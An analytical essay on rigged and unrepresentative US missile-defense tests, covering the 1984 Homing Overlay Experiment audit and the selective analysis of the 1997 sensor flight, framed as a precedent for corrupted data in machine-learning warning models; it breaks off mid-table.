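# Rigged and unrepresentative missile-defense tests as a precedent for corrupted data in AI warning models

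## How interceptor tests and warning models depend on data

The United States has worked on defenses against ballistic missiles since the 1950s. It has spent about $400 billion on them in 2020 dollars, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at the United States, so almost all the evidence of how these defenses would perform comes from flight tests and simulations. Managers and Congress use the result of a flight test to judge the system, and engineers use the measurements to prepare the software for the next flight. Often the same program plans the test, chooses the target, records the data and writes up the outcome.

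From 1993 on, insiders and outside critics accused two US programs of abusing that position in tests of the 1980s and 1990s. The alleged abuses included faking a result, making a test easier, analyzing only the convenient part of the data, and dropping the hard cases from later flights. Whatever the merits of each charge, together they raise the question of whether a program can corrupt the data behind its own strategic system without any enemy taking part.

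The same question applies to warning models, the machine-learning systems that help detect or classify missile launches from sensor data. Developers train these models on some recorded examples and test them on others, and they too work in programs that need good results to keep their funding.

### Warning of an attack and stopping one

Early warning means detecting an attack. A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes and leave a bright exhaust plume, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. For a launch from North Korea, the American Physical Society panel expects notice within about a minute, from satellites and from radars stationed near the launch area. Larger radars then follow the missile's path. Together, these sensors show that someone has launched a missile, where it came from, and which region it is heading toward. People then have to decide quickly how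 to respond, since a missile from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes.

Missile defense tries to stop the attack. The main US system for defending the homeland, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. An interceptor is a rocket that carries a kill vehicle, which steers itself into a warhead in space and destroys it by collision. The satellites and radars used for missile warning also provide the data used to direct interceptors. A warning system can miss a real attack, or it can report one that is not happening, and leaders might then retaliate against a country that has done nothing. An interceptor can fail by letting a warhead through or by being wasted on a harmless object.

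Earlier interceptors did not have to be as accurate. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, recounts that a US Zeus missile came within killing range of a long-range missile's warhead in July 1962, which counted as the first intercept of such a warhead. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in The Eagle by an Army command's historical office, states that until the 1980s every missile-defense interceptor relied on a nuclear explosive to make up for its poor aim. A kill vehicle, by contrast, must select the right object and collide with it.

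### Why a warhead is hard to pick out in space

After the engines stop, a warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the rocket's spent final stage, scraps of insulation, and other debris. The attacker can add decoys to confuse the defense, such as a balloon of aluminized plastic or a light replica of the warhead. On the ground, air would slow a balloon at once, making it easy to tell from a warhead, but in a near-vacuum there is too little drag to separate them, so both follow the same path. The American Physical Society panel estimates that the atmosphere strips light decoys away only in roughly the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

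An attacker could hide the warhead in a balloon among empty balloons, so that it resembles the decoys, instead of building a convincing copy of it. Discrimination means deciding which of several objects in space is the warhead.

The kill vehicle's sensor cannot make out objects' shapes in time to use them to tell the warhead from decoys. Wright and Gronlund (2002) explain why in *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8*. Both were scientists at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the program, but this part of their argument rests on geometry. The sensor's optics project an image of each object onto a grid of small detector elements. The farther away the object is, the fewer elements its image covers. When the image covers only one or a few, the sensor registers the object's overall brightness but not its shape.

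Their estimate of the distances assumes a sensor with a grid of 256 by 256 elements and a field of view one degree wide. At a range of 15 kilometers, one degree spans about 260 meters, so each element covers a patch about one meter across. The mock warhead in the tests they examined, an unarmed stand-in for the enemy's, was less than two meters long, so it would begin to show a shape only at about this range. The kill vehicle and the mock warhead close on each other at 7 to 12 kilometers per second, which leaves one to two seconds before impact. A kill vehicle that can accelerate sideways at ten times the force of gravity moves about 50 meters off its course in one second and about 200 in two. In one intercept test, the target objects were roughly a kilometer apart, so by the time the sensor could show that the kill vehicle was heading for a balloon, it would be too late to turn toward the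 warhead.

### Matching a signature to reference data

Until those last seconds, each object appears to the defense only as a point of light. The defense can measure each point's brightness in several wavelength bands and how that brightness changes. This record is the object's signature, which is the infrared or radar signal it gives off or reflects, as a sensor records it.

An object's signature can change. The infrared part combines the object's own heat with radiation from the sun and the earth that reflects off its surface. Wright and Gronlund list what can alter the signature. Shape and surface coating determine the temperature at which an object settles in sunlight, and mass affects how fast it reaches that temperature. A cone looks different from the side than from the nose, so its brightness rises and falls if it tumbles. A sphere's brightness stays steady as it turns, unless someone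 has painted stripes on it. A balloon that inflates badly has a different signature from one that inflates well. The time of day of the test also matters, because objects cool in the earth's shadow.

Software has to use these measurements to choose which object to hit. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), an audit of the 1997 sensor flight, gives the best public description of this process. In that test, a sensor built by Boeing flew past a mock warhead and decoys without trying to hit anything. The sensor converted the infrared radiation from each object into an electrical signal, turned the signal into numbers and sent them to a recorder on the ground. Boeing processed the numbers further after the flight. Discrimination software from TRW, Boeing's subcontractor, then extracted each signal's key characteristics, called features. It compared them with reference data, which were the features engineers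 expected from each type of object at that point in the flight, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the mock warhead. In a working weapon, a computer on the kill vehicle would do all of this by itself.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that software tells a warhead from a balloon by brightness alone. The reference data give the warhead a brightness of 10 and the balloon a brightness of 5, each with a typical error of 1. The sensor measures one object at 9.5 and another at 5.2. The first is half an error from the warhead's expected value and four and a half errors from the balloon's, so the software ranks it as the likelier warhead. If the enemy has used a different coating, however, the object at 9.5 could be the balloon and the one at 5.2 the warhead. The software would do the same arithmetic correctly and pick the balloon. Real software uses more features and better statistics,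 but it still relies on prior knowledge of what the attacker will release.

Before a flight, reference data come mostly from simulation. TRW ran 1,000 simulations to predict how the objects in the 1997 flight would appear to the sensor. Such predictions depend on assumptions about the targets, the sensor's viewing angle, and the timing of the encounter. The flight then supplied measurements to compare with the predictions, and one of its stated purposes was to collect signatures for later analysis.

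### Training data, test data and poisoned data

A machine-learning model forms its expectations from examples, called training data. Developers use a separate set of examples, the test data, to measure how well it has learned, because a model can score well on its training data simply by memorizing it.

Developers building a supermarket checkout camera that tells apples from pears might collect 2,000 correctly labeled photographs, train the model on 1,600 and hold back 400 for the test. If every photograph shows clean fruit on a white table, the model may score 99 percent and then fail on a pear in a plastic bag under shop lights. Such a test is unrepresentative because its conditions don't resemble those in which people would use the system. The developers could also raise the score by deleting blurred photographs before calculating it. Or a shopper who wants apples at the price of pears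 might slip pictures of apples labeled "pear" into the training data. This third fault is called data poisoning, and it is the only one that requires an adversary, someone who deliberately inserts or alters training data to make the model fail.

A missile program cannot quickly fix an unrepresentative test by collecting more data. The American Physical Society panel counted 20 intercept tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense between 1999 and 2024, fewer than one a year, at $200 million to $300 million each. A realistic test would use targets that resemble the threat, complex countermeasures, and launch times unknown to the defenders. Because there are so few flights, the program relies on computer models to fill the gaps, and the choice of what to include in a single flight can matter a great deal. Examples of real attacks are even scarcer for developers of warning models. They can draw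 on missile tests and space launches, but nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack from which a model could learn.

Reference data do for discrimination software roughly what training does for a model. Both provide expectations, set before the event, that a computer compares with each new signal, and both can cause errors when an object looks unlike anything the engineers allowed for. Engineers predict reference data from simulations, so an auditor who doubts a number can at least ask which assumption produced it. A trained model's expectations come from examples and are spread over many numerical settings that no engineer chose individually. If the developers leave out all the examples of tumbling warheads, the model may never learn to recognize one, and its code will not show the omission. The distinction is not absolute, because developers can also train a model on simulated signals,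 and measurements from one flight can help engineers build the reference data for the next, as a team of government-funded scientists remarked about the 1997 flight, according to GAO.

### Chronology

The two disputes, one over the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment and one over the later National Missile Defense program, span almost twenty years.

- 1983–1984: The Army flew the Homing Overlay Experiment, an attempt to hit a mock warhead with a non-nuclear interceptor that steered by infrared sensor. The targets came from California and the interceptors from Kwajalein in the Pacific. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* dates the first three flights to February, May and December 1983. The fourth took place on 10 June 1984, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1984* (1995).
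- August 1993: The New York Times reported claims that the program had rigged the fourth flight, which the Los Angeles Times relayed in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. Les Aspin, the Secretary of Defense, authorized an investigation.
- July 1994: GAO published its audit of the affair, *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994). Congress had asked it about any plan to deceive, about whether the interceptor and target really collided, and about the suitability of the target. It also asked whether the interceptor had hidden guidance equipment and whether officials had described its performance accurately.
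- April 1996: Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired the month before, sued the company over its discrimination software. She used the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf.
- June 1997: Boeing's sensor made its flight past the mock warhead and decoys, under the name Integrated Flight Test 1A. A competing sensor from Raytheon made a similar flight in January 1998.
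- October 1999 to July 2000: The program held its first three intercept tests. The first was on 2 October 1999, by the account of the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), and the others followed in January and July 2000. In May 2000 Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the White House to allege that Boeing and TRW had misrepresented the 1997 flight.
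- February 2002: GAO published two audits of the 1997 flight on the same day, the 28th, under the same main title. One reviewed the flight's results and limitations. The other, also called *Missile Defense* (2002), reviewed the allegations about it.

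## The planned deception and the easier target of 1984

In 1993, critics alleged that the Army had faked the Homing Overlay Experiment's one success. Auditors concluded a year later that the success was real, but they also found that there had been an earlier plan to fake a hit and that officials had made the target easier to see.

Faking a result means making the record show something that did not happen, such as a collision when the interceptor missed, or a sensor steering the interceptor when something else did. Target enhancement means changing a test target so that the sensor finds it more easily. A hit on an enhanced target can be genuine, but an enemy would not provide the same conditions. A program may or may not disclose that it has enhanced a target.

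### Three misses and a hit

According to GAO, the interceptor had to locate and track its target with its own sensor before colliding with it, and the target was supposed to represent a Soviet reentry vehicle, the body that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. So the Army was testing whether the interceptor could find a realistic target as well as hit it.

The interceptor was about 21.5 meters tall and weighed 31 metric tons, including a 1.2-ton kill vehicle on top, according to The Eagle. To keep the timing realistic, the Army waited until radar had picked up the target before launching the interceptor from Kwajalein, about 20 minutes into the target's flight. Above the atmosphere, the kill vehicle's computer predicted where the target would be and pointed a deeply cooled infrared sensor there. When the sensor detected something, the software calculated a more exact path and assessed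 every object in view to identify the real target. Just before impact, the kill vehicle opened a frame of weighted ribs about four meters across, like an umbrella without its cloth.

The frame allowed the kill vehicle to be off by roughly two meters and still strike. *Lockheed HOE* (Parsch, 2003) gives the closing speed as about 6.1 kilometers per second. At that speed, the two objects would cross the width of the frame in less than a thousandth of a second. A distant observer using radar or a telescope would have trouble telling a hit from a miss of a few meters, and would mostly have to judge by whether the target broke up.

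The first three flights missed. Parsch attributes the February 1983 miss to a failure in the infrared sensor and the May and December misses to faults in the guidance system. In June 1984, Major General Lyle Barker, the Army's chief of information, said publicly that three earlier attempts had failed, according to The Press in *Success in U.S. missile tests* (1984). Later accounts are more favorable. The Eagle calls the three flights "not completely successful" and credits them with 90 percent of the required data, while *Striking a Bullet with a Bullet* (2020), a history by Lockheed Martin, the company that built the interceptor, describes "limited success". These descriptions don't contradict Barker's, because a flight that misses can still yield useful measurements. But none of the three flights had shown that the interceptor could hit anything, and the Army and its contractors knew that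 the fourth was their last chance.

On 10 June 1984, the kill vehicle hit the mock warhead more than 160 kilometers above the Pacific. Radar and optical sensors on Kwajalein recorded the target's destruction, as did an instrumented aircraft.

### The beacon story and the denials

Nine years later, four unnamed former officials of the Reagan administration told The New York Times that the program had rigged this flight. According to their account, summarized in *Star Wars 'fake' fooled the world* (Reeves, 1993), officials had wanted the Soviet Union to cripple itself with debt by paying for countermeasures, and Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense from 1981 to 1987, had approved a deception to that end. False information from this effort then reached Congress in closed briefings. One military officer told the newspaper that nobody had designed the program to deceive Congress but that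 it "was used improperly", according to the Los Angeles Times.

A project scientist said the team rigged the fourth flight because another failure would have cost the program hundreds of millions of dollars in Congress. "We put a beacon with a certain frequency on the target vehicle," the scientist said, adding that the interceptor carried a receiver.

In this version, the interceptor did hit the target, but it had followed a radio signal, and the claim that its infrared sensor had steered it was false. Wreckage could not settle the charge, so an investigator would have to find out what equipment the interceptor carried and which signals its computer had used. If the charge was true, the program's history also needed correcting, because by Reeves's summary the scientists did not achieve the same feat legitimately until nearly seven years later.

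Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny to The New York Times that he had approved a deception. After the story came out, he denied that anyone had deceived Congress and called the charge "a pile of nonsense". He later said there had been no reason to deceive Moscow either, because the Soviets already knew what the Americans were doing. *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, a September 1993 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, collected this and other denials. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defense official, said the interceptor had no receiver and the beacon's signals were too weak and of the wrong type to guide it. Eugene Fox, a retired major general who had commanded the Army's missile-defense organization, vouched for the test's "complete scientific integrity".

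Daniel Graham, a retired general who ran a group that promoted missile defense, made the best technical argument against the beacon story. To make an infrared-guided interceptor follow a radio signal, Lockheed would have had to install a different guidance system, bring many engineers into the secret, and count on the new equipment to work perfectly on its first flight. This is a good reason to doubt that a beacon was used, but it doesn't rule out simpler ways to improve the odds, such as changing the target. The Army was less categorical than its defenders. Aviation Week (1993) reported that Army officials strenuously denied the rigging but acknowledged that people could have misconstrued some of what they had done.

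Other commentators treated the rigging as fact while it was still an allegation. *SDI* (1993), an article in Arms Control Today, called it a revelation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's Strategic Deception Initiative*, an opinion piece that took the opposite side from the newspaper's other one, also accepted it. The piece quoted John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, who saw the affair as evidence of a national security system that would "never tell the truth when a lie will do". Aspin, the defense secretary at the time, had been more careful when he ordered the investigation. According to The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993), he said that any allegation of misleading Congress "raises serious questions".

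### What the auditors found

In a July 1994 report, GAO rejected the accusation about the fourth flight but confirmed that the Defense Department had planned to deceive Moscow, which Weinberger had dismissed as pointless.

The plan was to make near misses look like hits. Stars and Stripes, in *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), reported that officials had put explosives and a sensor on the target so that it would blow up even if the interceptor flew past. They hoped to influence arms control negotiations and Soviet spending on countermeasures. The deception could work only if the interceptor passed close to the target, because an explosion with the interceptor far away would not look like a hit. The early flights missed by too much for it to work.

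The accounts differ on how long the plan lasted. According to GAO's summary, it was in place for the first two flights and the department dropped it before the third, between May and December 1983. Stars and Stripes counted three flights in which the miss was too wide for the deception to work, and put the end of the plan in 1984. Leftover equipment may explain the difference, though this is only a guess. GAO also found that some of the deception hardware remained on the target after the plan was dropped, without interfering with the interceptor, so a reporter could have counted the third flight if its target still had explosives on board. In both accounts, officials had given up the plan before the fourth flight.

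The department never told Congress about the plan. If the interceptor had come close in February or May 1983 and the target had exploded on cue, the department would presumably have announced a hit. The announcement would have been meant to deceive Moscow, but Congress would have believed it too unless someone corrected it in private. The officer who complained of improper use in 1993 seems to have had this kind of spillover in mind. GAO found that the plan did not affect the outcome of either flight, but a false hit stayed out of the record because the interceptor's aim was poor.

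Because officials had put explosives on earlier targets as part of the deception plan, the destruction of the fourth flight's target did not by itself prove a collision. GAO examined analyses of the flight data and found them consistent with the Army's claim that the interceptor and target had collided. It concluded that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target.

The accusers were right that the target carried a beacon, but according to the investigators' statement in The Eagle, it was there to help ground crews track the target for safety. It was of a type that could not give an interceptor its final guidance, and the interceptor had no receiver for it. The records also supported the Army's claim that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided the final maneuvers. Someone who knew of both a secret deception plan and the beacon could have wrongly assumed they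 were connected. That does not explain why one scientist said "we had a receiver", as if from direct knowledge. The scientist was anonymous, so nobody outside the newspaper could check what part, if any, this person had played in the work.

GAO did find that officials had helped the interceptor in one way: they had increased the target's infrared visibility to make detection more likely, because they were uncertain how well the sensor would perform. GAO considered this reasonable. It found that the department had not reported the enhancement to Congress, but also that the Army and the department had not misrepresented the experiment's performance. Those two findings are compatible only if "performance" refers to what the interceptor did and not to how easy its target was to see.

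### What a brighter target changes

GAO's summary does not describe how the target was enhanced or by how much. In general, a program can warm a target before launch, coat it with a material that radiates heat better, or turn its broad side toward the sensor. A simple calculation shows that the size of the enhancement matters more than the method.

Suppose a sensor can first detect an ordinary target at 300 kilometers. At a closing speed of 6.1 kilometers per second, that leaves about 49 seconds before impact. If the program makes the target twice as bright, the sensor can detect it √2 times as far away, at about 424 kilometers, because infrared radiation weakens with the square of the distance. That leaves about 70 seconds.

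The extra time also makes steering easier. A kill vehicle that accelerates steadily sideways needs an acceleration of 2*d*/*t*² to correct an error of distance *d* in time *t*. If it starts 10 kilometers off course, it needs about 8.3 meters per second squared with the ordinary target and about 4.1 with the brighter one, so doubling the brightness halves the required acceleration. The numbers other than the closing speed are invented, but this relationship holds generally. An enhancement meant only to help the sensor find the target can therefore also help the kill vehicle hit it.

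Enhancing the target would have made no difference to the outcome if the sensor could have detected an ordinary target with plenty of time to spare. That depends on how faint an ordinary target would have looked in the June 1984 test and how well the sensor was working that day. GAO judged the enhancement reasonable, but that does not establish whether the interceptor would have missed without it.

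Officials were unsure enough of the sensor to brighten the target, although what they told the public in 1984 suggested a comfortable margin. The Press reported their claim that the sensor could detect the heat of a human body from more than 1,600 kilometers away against the cold background of space. An interceptor closing at 6.1 kilometers per second takes more than four minutes to cover that distance. By that account, the sensor should not have needed much help to detect an object the size of a warhead.

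The two can be reconciled innocently. The body-heat figure may have described what the sensor could do when everything worked, and engineers who had seen an infrared sensor fail in February 1983 had good reason to doubt that everything would work. But the newspaper's readers learned only the confident figure, not the doubt or the brighter target.

### Whether an undisclosed easing counts as rigging

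According to Stars and Stripes, GAO described the efforts to help the fourth flight as "secretive but not deceptive". Senator David Pryor of Arkansas, who had asked for the investigation, remained convinced that the enhancements were part of "a pattern of deception".

A sound engineering argument supports GAO's view. The Army had one interceptor flight left and had never hit a target. If the sensor had failed to find the target, the Army would have learned nothing about whether a kill vehicle could steer itself into a collision, which was the most novel part of the experiment. Engineers often make one step of a test easier to reach the next. The kill vehicle still had to detect the target, track it and steer into it at more than six kilometers per second.

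However, finding the target was part of the experiment's purpose, and the target was supposed to resemble a Soviet one. GAO had been stricter about targets before. Its *High Altitude, High Speed Target Program* (1980) criticized a planned target for testing air defenses because it would not represent the threat well enough to evaluate those weapons. The report said that a proper target needed realistic radar and infrared signatures, and that the Defense Department should either fix the program or cancel it.

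The two verdicts are compatible if a first experiment deserves more latitude than the evaluation of a weapon. But that latitude applies only while people treat the result as a first experiment, and they soon relied on this one for more. In 1993, members of Congress worried that what officials had told them about the test might have been a faulty basis for the $30 billion invested in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense effort President Reagan announced in 1983.

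Pryor's case rests largely on intent, and the history gives it some support. The department had planned to deceive a foreign government without telling Congress, and it then withheld another change to the target from Congress. But while an explosive makes a miss look like a hit, a brighter target does not hide a miss, so if the interceptor had failed in June 1984, everyone would have seen it.

The fourth flight is probably best described as a genuine hit on an easier target, about which the department kept a misleading silence. Officials did not settle the outcome in advance, but they did rig the test in the sense of secretly improving the odds. The auditors' word "reasonable" does not answer that charge, because a good reason for brightening a target is not a reason for hiding the change. The department may have kept quiet for security reasons, since announcing the enhancement would have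 revealed to Moscow that the Army doubted its own sensor. That could justify leaving it out of a press release, but hardly out of a closed briefing to Congress.

The measurements are the same whether officials brightened the target for good reasons or bad ones, so people who use the data later need to know how large the change was and whether anyone recorded it.

| Practice | GAO's finding | Likely mistake by a later user who does not know |
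|---|---|---|
| Explosive on the target, set to go off on a near miss | A real plan, dropped before the third flight, with no effect on results | Counting a miss as a hit |
| Beacon on the target, with a receiver on the interceptor | A safety beacon, but no receiver | Crediting the infrared sensor with steering that a radio signal did |
| Target made brighter in infrared | Confirmed, and judged reasonable | Overestimating how far away the sensor can find an ordinary warhead |

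A user who learns that a result was faked has to throw it out, though some of the measurements may still be usable. Enhancing the target does less damage if the program records the size of the enhancement. In the example above, an engineer who knows that the target was twice as bright can divide the detection range of 424 kilometers by √2 to get the 300 kilometers that an ordinary target would have given. An engineer who knows only that the target was brighter can treat 424 kilometers as an upper limit. An engineer who doesn't know about the enhancement will use 424 kilometers, and may design a defense that finds real warheads about 20 seconds later than planned.

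Signatures can carry the same error into discrimination. The software in the earlier example is set to expect a brightness of 10 from a warhead and 5 from a balloon, give or take 1. Suppose engineers instead enter 20 for the warhead, having taken the value from a test in which the program had doubled the target's brightness. A real warhead with its ordinary brightness of 10 is then 10 units from the warhead value and only 5 from the balloon value. The software would rank it as a balloon, even if the test that supplied the 20 had been a complete success.

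Late in fiscal year 1984, the Army awarded four contracts, worth about $500,000 each, to define the concept for a new interceptor called ERIS, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History. *Hit to Kill*, a history of such interceptors, explains that ERIS used technology from the Homing Overlay Experiment and would select its target by comparing flight signatures. Such a design depends on knowing when someone has altered a signature, whether or not its engineers used measurements of the 1984 target.

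### What the Army's histories leave out

This information was easy to lose. The U.S. Army Center of Military History published its account of the fourth flight in 1995, the year after the audit. The account describes the destruction of an unarmed reentry vehicle "by direct impact" but mentions neither the deception plan nor the enhancement.

The Eagle's 2007 article omits the explosives on the target, the enhancement, and the department's failure to tell Congress about either. These omissions are more surprising because the article discusses the investigation at some length. It quotes the conclusion that nobody had rigged the experiment and that the beacon could not have rigged it, and it explains the missing receiver. It also complains that the conclusions went "widely unreported", although Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for American troops, had covered them within days.

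An engineer who looked up the flight in The Eagle would learn that the Army had delayed the launch to make the test as realistic as possible, but not that it had made the target easier to find. Lockheed Martin's history, which lists The Eagle's article among its sources, omits the allegations and the audit, and presents today's major American missile-defense systems as building on technology that the experiment introduced. A reader who saw only the 1993 Arms Control Today article would be misled in the other direction, and would probably dismiss a genuine collision as a fraud.

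## The 1997 sensor flight and the data left out of its analysis

The 1997 dispute is mostly about what happened after the flight, whereas the 1984 dispute was about what officials had done to a target beforehand. Boeing's sensor recorded genuine signals from a mock warhead and decoys. Boeing and TRW then reported that TRW's software had picked out the mock warhead, but they had used about a third of the signals to reach that result.

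An analysis is selective when it reports a result from only part of the data and the choice of that part could have produced the result. Leaving data out does not by itself make an analysis selective. If a thermometer breaks halfway through an experiment, an engineer should discard the later readings. Leaving data out becomes a problem when the engineer could have chosen several different cutoffs and the result might depend on which one was used.

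### What the flight was for

The flight took place on 24 June 1997 (Godfrey 2007, *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, a report for the Pentagon). Program officials told GAO that they regarded it as an experiment to reduce the risk in later flights. They wanted to know whether the sensor could operate in space, how small a difference in infrared radiation it could detect, and whether its calibration was accurate. They also wanted to collect signatures to study afterwards. They did not intend to show that the sensor met its performance requirements, or to award a contract based on the flight.

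Boeing and TRW told GAO that program officials added a test of TRW's discrimination software to the objectives immediately before the flight because they saw an excellent opportunity, although the tools needed to process the data did not exist yet. TRW therefore had to produce a discrimination result within 60 days, using unfinished software.

GAO lists nine target objects: the mock warhead, three light replicas (two medium and one small), and five balloons (two small, two medium and one large). The launch stage that released them also drifted into view, so the software had to distinguish it from the warhead too. Godfrey counts nine decoys plus the mock warhead, perhaps because he includes the launch stage. One medium balloon inflated only partially and ended up in the wrong place, and the small replica moved differently than expected.

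### Tracking the objects by hand

The sensor collected signals from the targets for about 54 seconds. Before software can compare an object's signature with reference data, a process called tracking has to match the object's point of light in one image with its point in the next. If tracking switches between a balloon and the warhead halfway through, the software receives a signature that is half balloon and half warhead.

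TRW's tracking software was not working yet, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand and passed the signals to TRW, which ran them through a test version of its discrimination software. According to GAO, the test version was almost identical to the discrimination part of the software meant for the kill vehicle.

Hand tracking mattered because the sensor kept detecting objects that were not there. GAO notes that so many false alarms could overwhelm automatic tracking software, whereas a person can ignore them. Boeing had little choice but to track by hand because the automatic tracking software was unfinished. At best, the analysis showed what the discrimination software could do after an engineer had separated the real objects from the false ones, which nobody could do for a kill vehicle in the last minute before an intercept.

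### Hot detectors and a noisy power supply

An infrared detector has to be very cold, or its own heat adds noise to the signal. During the flight, an obstruction in the flow of cooling gas left Boeing's detectors 20 to 30 percent hotter than intended. GAO hired experts at Utah State University to assess the effect. They estimated that the heat reduced the sensor's detection range by about 7 percent, and concluded that it had not drastically degraded the sensor's performance.

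That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experts compared the strength of the signals with the noise and did not evaluate discrimination. Discrimination depends on measuring brightness accurately, and the experts found that the measurements had lost precision, especially in one of the sensor's two infrared bands. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory had separately found large errors in the sensor's measurements. Boeing had not calibrated the sensor for such high temperatures, so it used a star of known brightness to correct the readings during the flight. Boeing later told GAO that the corrections worked in one band but not in the other.

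The power supply caused a different problem by adding electrical noise, which looked like extra objects once Boeing processed the signals. False alarms exceeded Boeing's limit by more than 200 to 1, which the Utah State experts blamed mainly on the power supply. Boeing had also designed its noise-removal software for a kill vehicle that could turn quickly. The rocket carrying the sensor turned slowly, so the software sometimes removed the entire signal along with the noise.

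Boeing and TRW engineers knew about the cooling problem before launch, and Boeing's engineers also knew that the power supply was noisy, though it turned out noisier than they expected. Because of these problems, Boeing decided before the flight to waive most of its own requirements for the sensor. It could do so because the government had not imposed them, and waiving a requirement beforehand is more honest than dropping it after a bad result. But the waivers also meant that nobody had to say in advance what would count as failure.

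Boeing and TRW still reported some results against the waived requirements in August 1997, as GAO's audit records:

| Requirement | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Detect the targets at a set distance | Exceeded, at 107 percent of the distance |
| Detect the targets with a set probability | Met |
| Keep false alarms below a set level | Missed by more than 200 to 1 |
| Measure infrared radiation to a set precision | Met in one band, missed in the other |
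| Measure the targets' direction to a set precision | Better than required |
| Tell closely spaced objects apart | Not tested, because the targets did not separate as planned |
| Cool the detectors in a set time | Missed, because they never reached the desired temperature |
| Hold the detectors below a set temperature | Held longer than required, but at a higher temperature |

The claim about distance is misleading on its own, because Boeing's specification required the sensor to achieve the distance, the detection probability and the low false-alarm rate all at once. A sensor that reports objects everywhere will also report the real ones early, so the distance means little when there are 200 times too many false alarms. Boeing's chief scientist later told GAO that the flight did not allow an accurate estimate of the detection probability, and GAO's audit describes the flight as unsuitable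 for checking the distance requirement. In a letter to one of the congressmen who had requested GAO's audits, their lead technical analyst called Boeing's claim to have exceeded the distance false (Ghoshroy, 2005). The reported detection probability is also doubtful, because four months later Boeing and TRW described it as lower than expected.

### "Success" and "excellent"

In their report of 22 August 1997, Boeing and TRW called the flight a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent". They also wrote in the summary that all the sensor's subsystems had operated normally, but in the body they described the hot detectors, the noise and the false alarms.

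When GAO asked about the wording, Boeing replied that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data at those temperatures. That is praise for the sensor's toughness, but someone who read only the summary would assume the sensor had worked as designed. GAO concluded that such undefined words made misunderstanding more likely, though it did not accuse the contractors of lying.

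The flight was meant to collect signatures and did collect some, so it can fairly be called a success at that, but much less fairly a successful test of discrimination. Godfrey, who ran the Air Force's office for basic research, found the claims that the flight had demonstrated discrimination "overly broad" and not fully supported by the data.

### The missing early signals

Boeing and TRW based their discrimination result on 17 of the 54 seconds of signals that the sensor collected. That is 31 percent, which agrees with GAO's figure of about one-third. Most of the signals the companies left out came from the early part of the flight.

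TRW told GAO that the sensor kept losing the targets' signals while the detectors' temperature was fluctuating. To avoid following false alarms, TRW had designed its software to drop an object if it received no new data on it for a certain time. The gaps would have made the software drop every object and start the discrimination over. Boeing therefore concentrated on the signals recorded after the temperature had settled and the data had become continuous.

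TRW also said it left out data because its test software could not process the full set of signals. A more advanced version became available shortly before the August report, and TRW officials told GAO that this version had also ranked the mock warhead first when they ran it on the expanded set. GAO found no such analysis in the August report. The contractors' April 1998 addendum included a few more seconds of data from near the end of the flight but still none from the beginning.

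The physical reason for leaving out the signals from before the 17 seconds is convincing. Godfrey found general agreement that they were too noisy to be of much use. Excluding them is reasonable for judging whether the software can recognize a warhead from decent measurements, but they are relevant to whether the sensor and software together could do so.

### The missing final seconds

The omission of signals from the end of the flight is harder to explain, because they came after the sensor had begun collecting data continuously. Schwartz, the engineer TRW had fired, alleged that the company left them out because its software had selected a decoy as the target during those seconds, but others offered innocent explanations.

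The Phase One Engineering Team, a group of government-funded scientists who reviewed TRW's software in 1998, said TRW stopped using the data when objects began leaving the sensor's field of view. GAO checked this against the infrared images and could not confirm it. Several seconds of the excluded data came from before any object began to leave.

Boeing said the images streaked because the sensor was flying past the targets instead of heading toward them as a kill vehicle would. If so, engineers could learn little about a real intercept from the streaked signals. But GAO could not confirm that the August analysis had included all the signals that did not streak, so streaking may not explain all the omitted data.

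Some critics believed that up to 11 more seconds of data were usable and that analyzing them would have led the software to choose a decoy. A new analysis for Godfrey's investigation identified about 7 usable seconds before the images began to streak and several objects left the view for good. The contractors could therefore have used at least some of the missing data, and neither physical explanation accounts for where they stopped. Two members of the engineering team, both from Lincoln Laboratory, argued that the extra seconds did not matter because the software would already have selected the mock warhead by then. Godfrey thought the team could have learned more by including them, but treated the choice as a matter of professional judgment, not misconduct.

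The contractors analyzed several extra seconds in the April 1998 addendum. In those seconds, one decoy rose in the software's ranking, but the mock warhead stayed first. Godfrey reports the same result for the 7 additional seconds. A retired scientist who had worked on TRW's analysis suggested to him that the decoy rose because of an artifact of the objects' rapid motion across the field of view. GAO could not determine whether any more of the excluded data were useful, or whether another object would have ranked first in them. The remaining disagreement therefore concerns roughly the last four of the critics' 11 seconds. Godfrey says that streaking or objects leaving the view had already affected the data by then.

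Some newspapers and broadcasters missed this distinction when GAO's audits became public in March 2002. GAO had found only that nobody had independently verified the contractors' claim, which leaves open whether the software worked. Fox News' *GAO* reported that the software began to identify a decoy as the warhead near the end of the flight, which Schwartz had alleged but the auditors had not found. The article also gave the analyzed portion as about 12 seconds out of more than 60. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* said the flight had shown that the kill vehicle "couldn't distinguish" a mock warhead from decoys, while the Associated Press' *GAO says key missile defense sensor failed* (2002) said more mildly that it had "trouble distinguishing" the two.

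### What the contractors disclosed, and when

Boeing and TRW eventually put all the main problems in writing, but it took them until the following spring:

| Date | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 1997 | Briefing charts | The sensor detected the targets, and the software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys |
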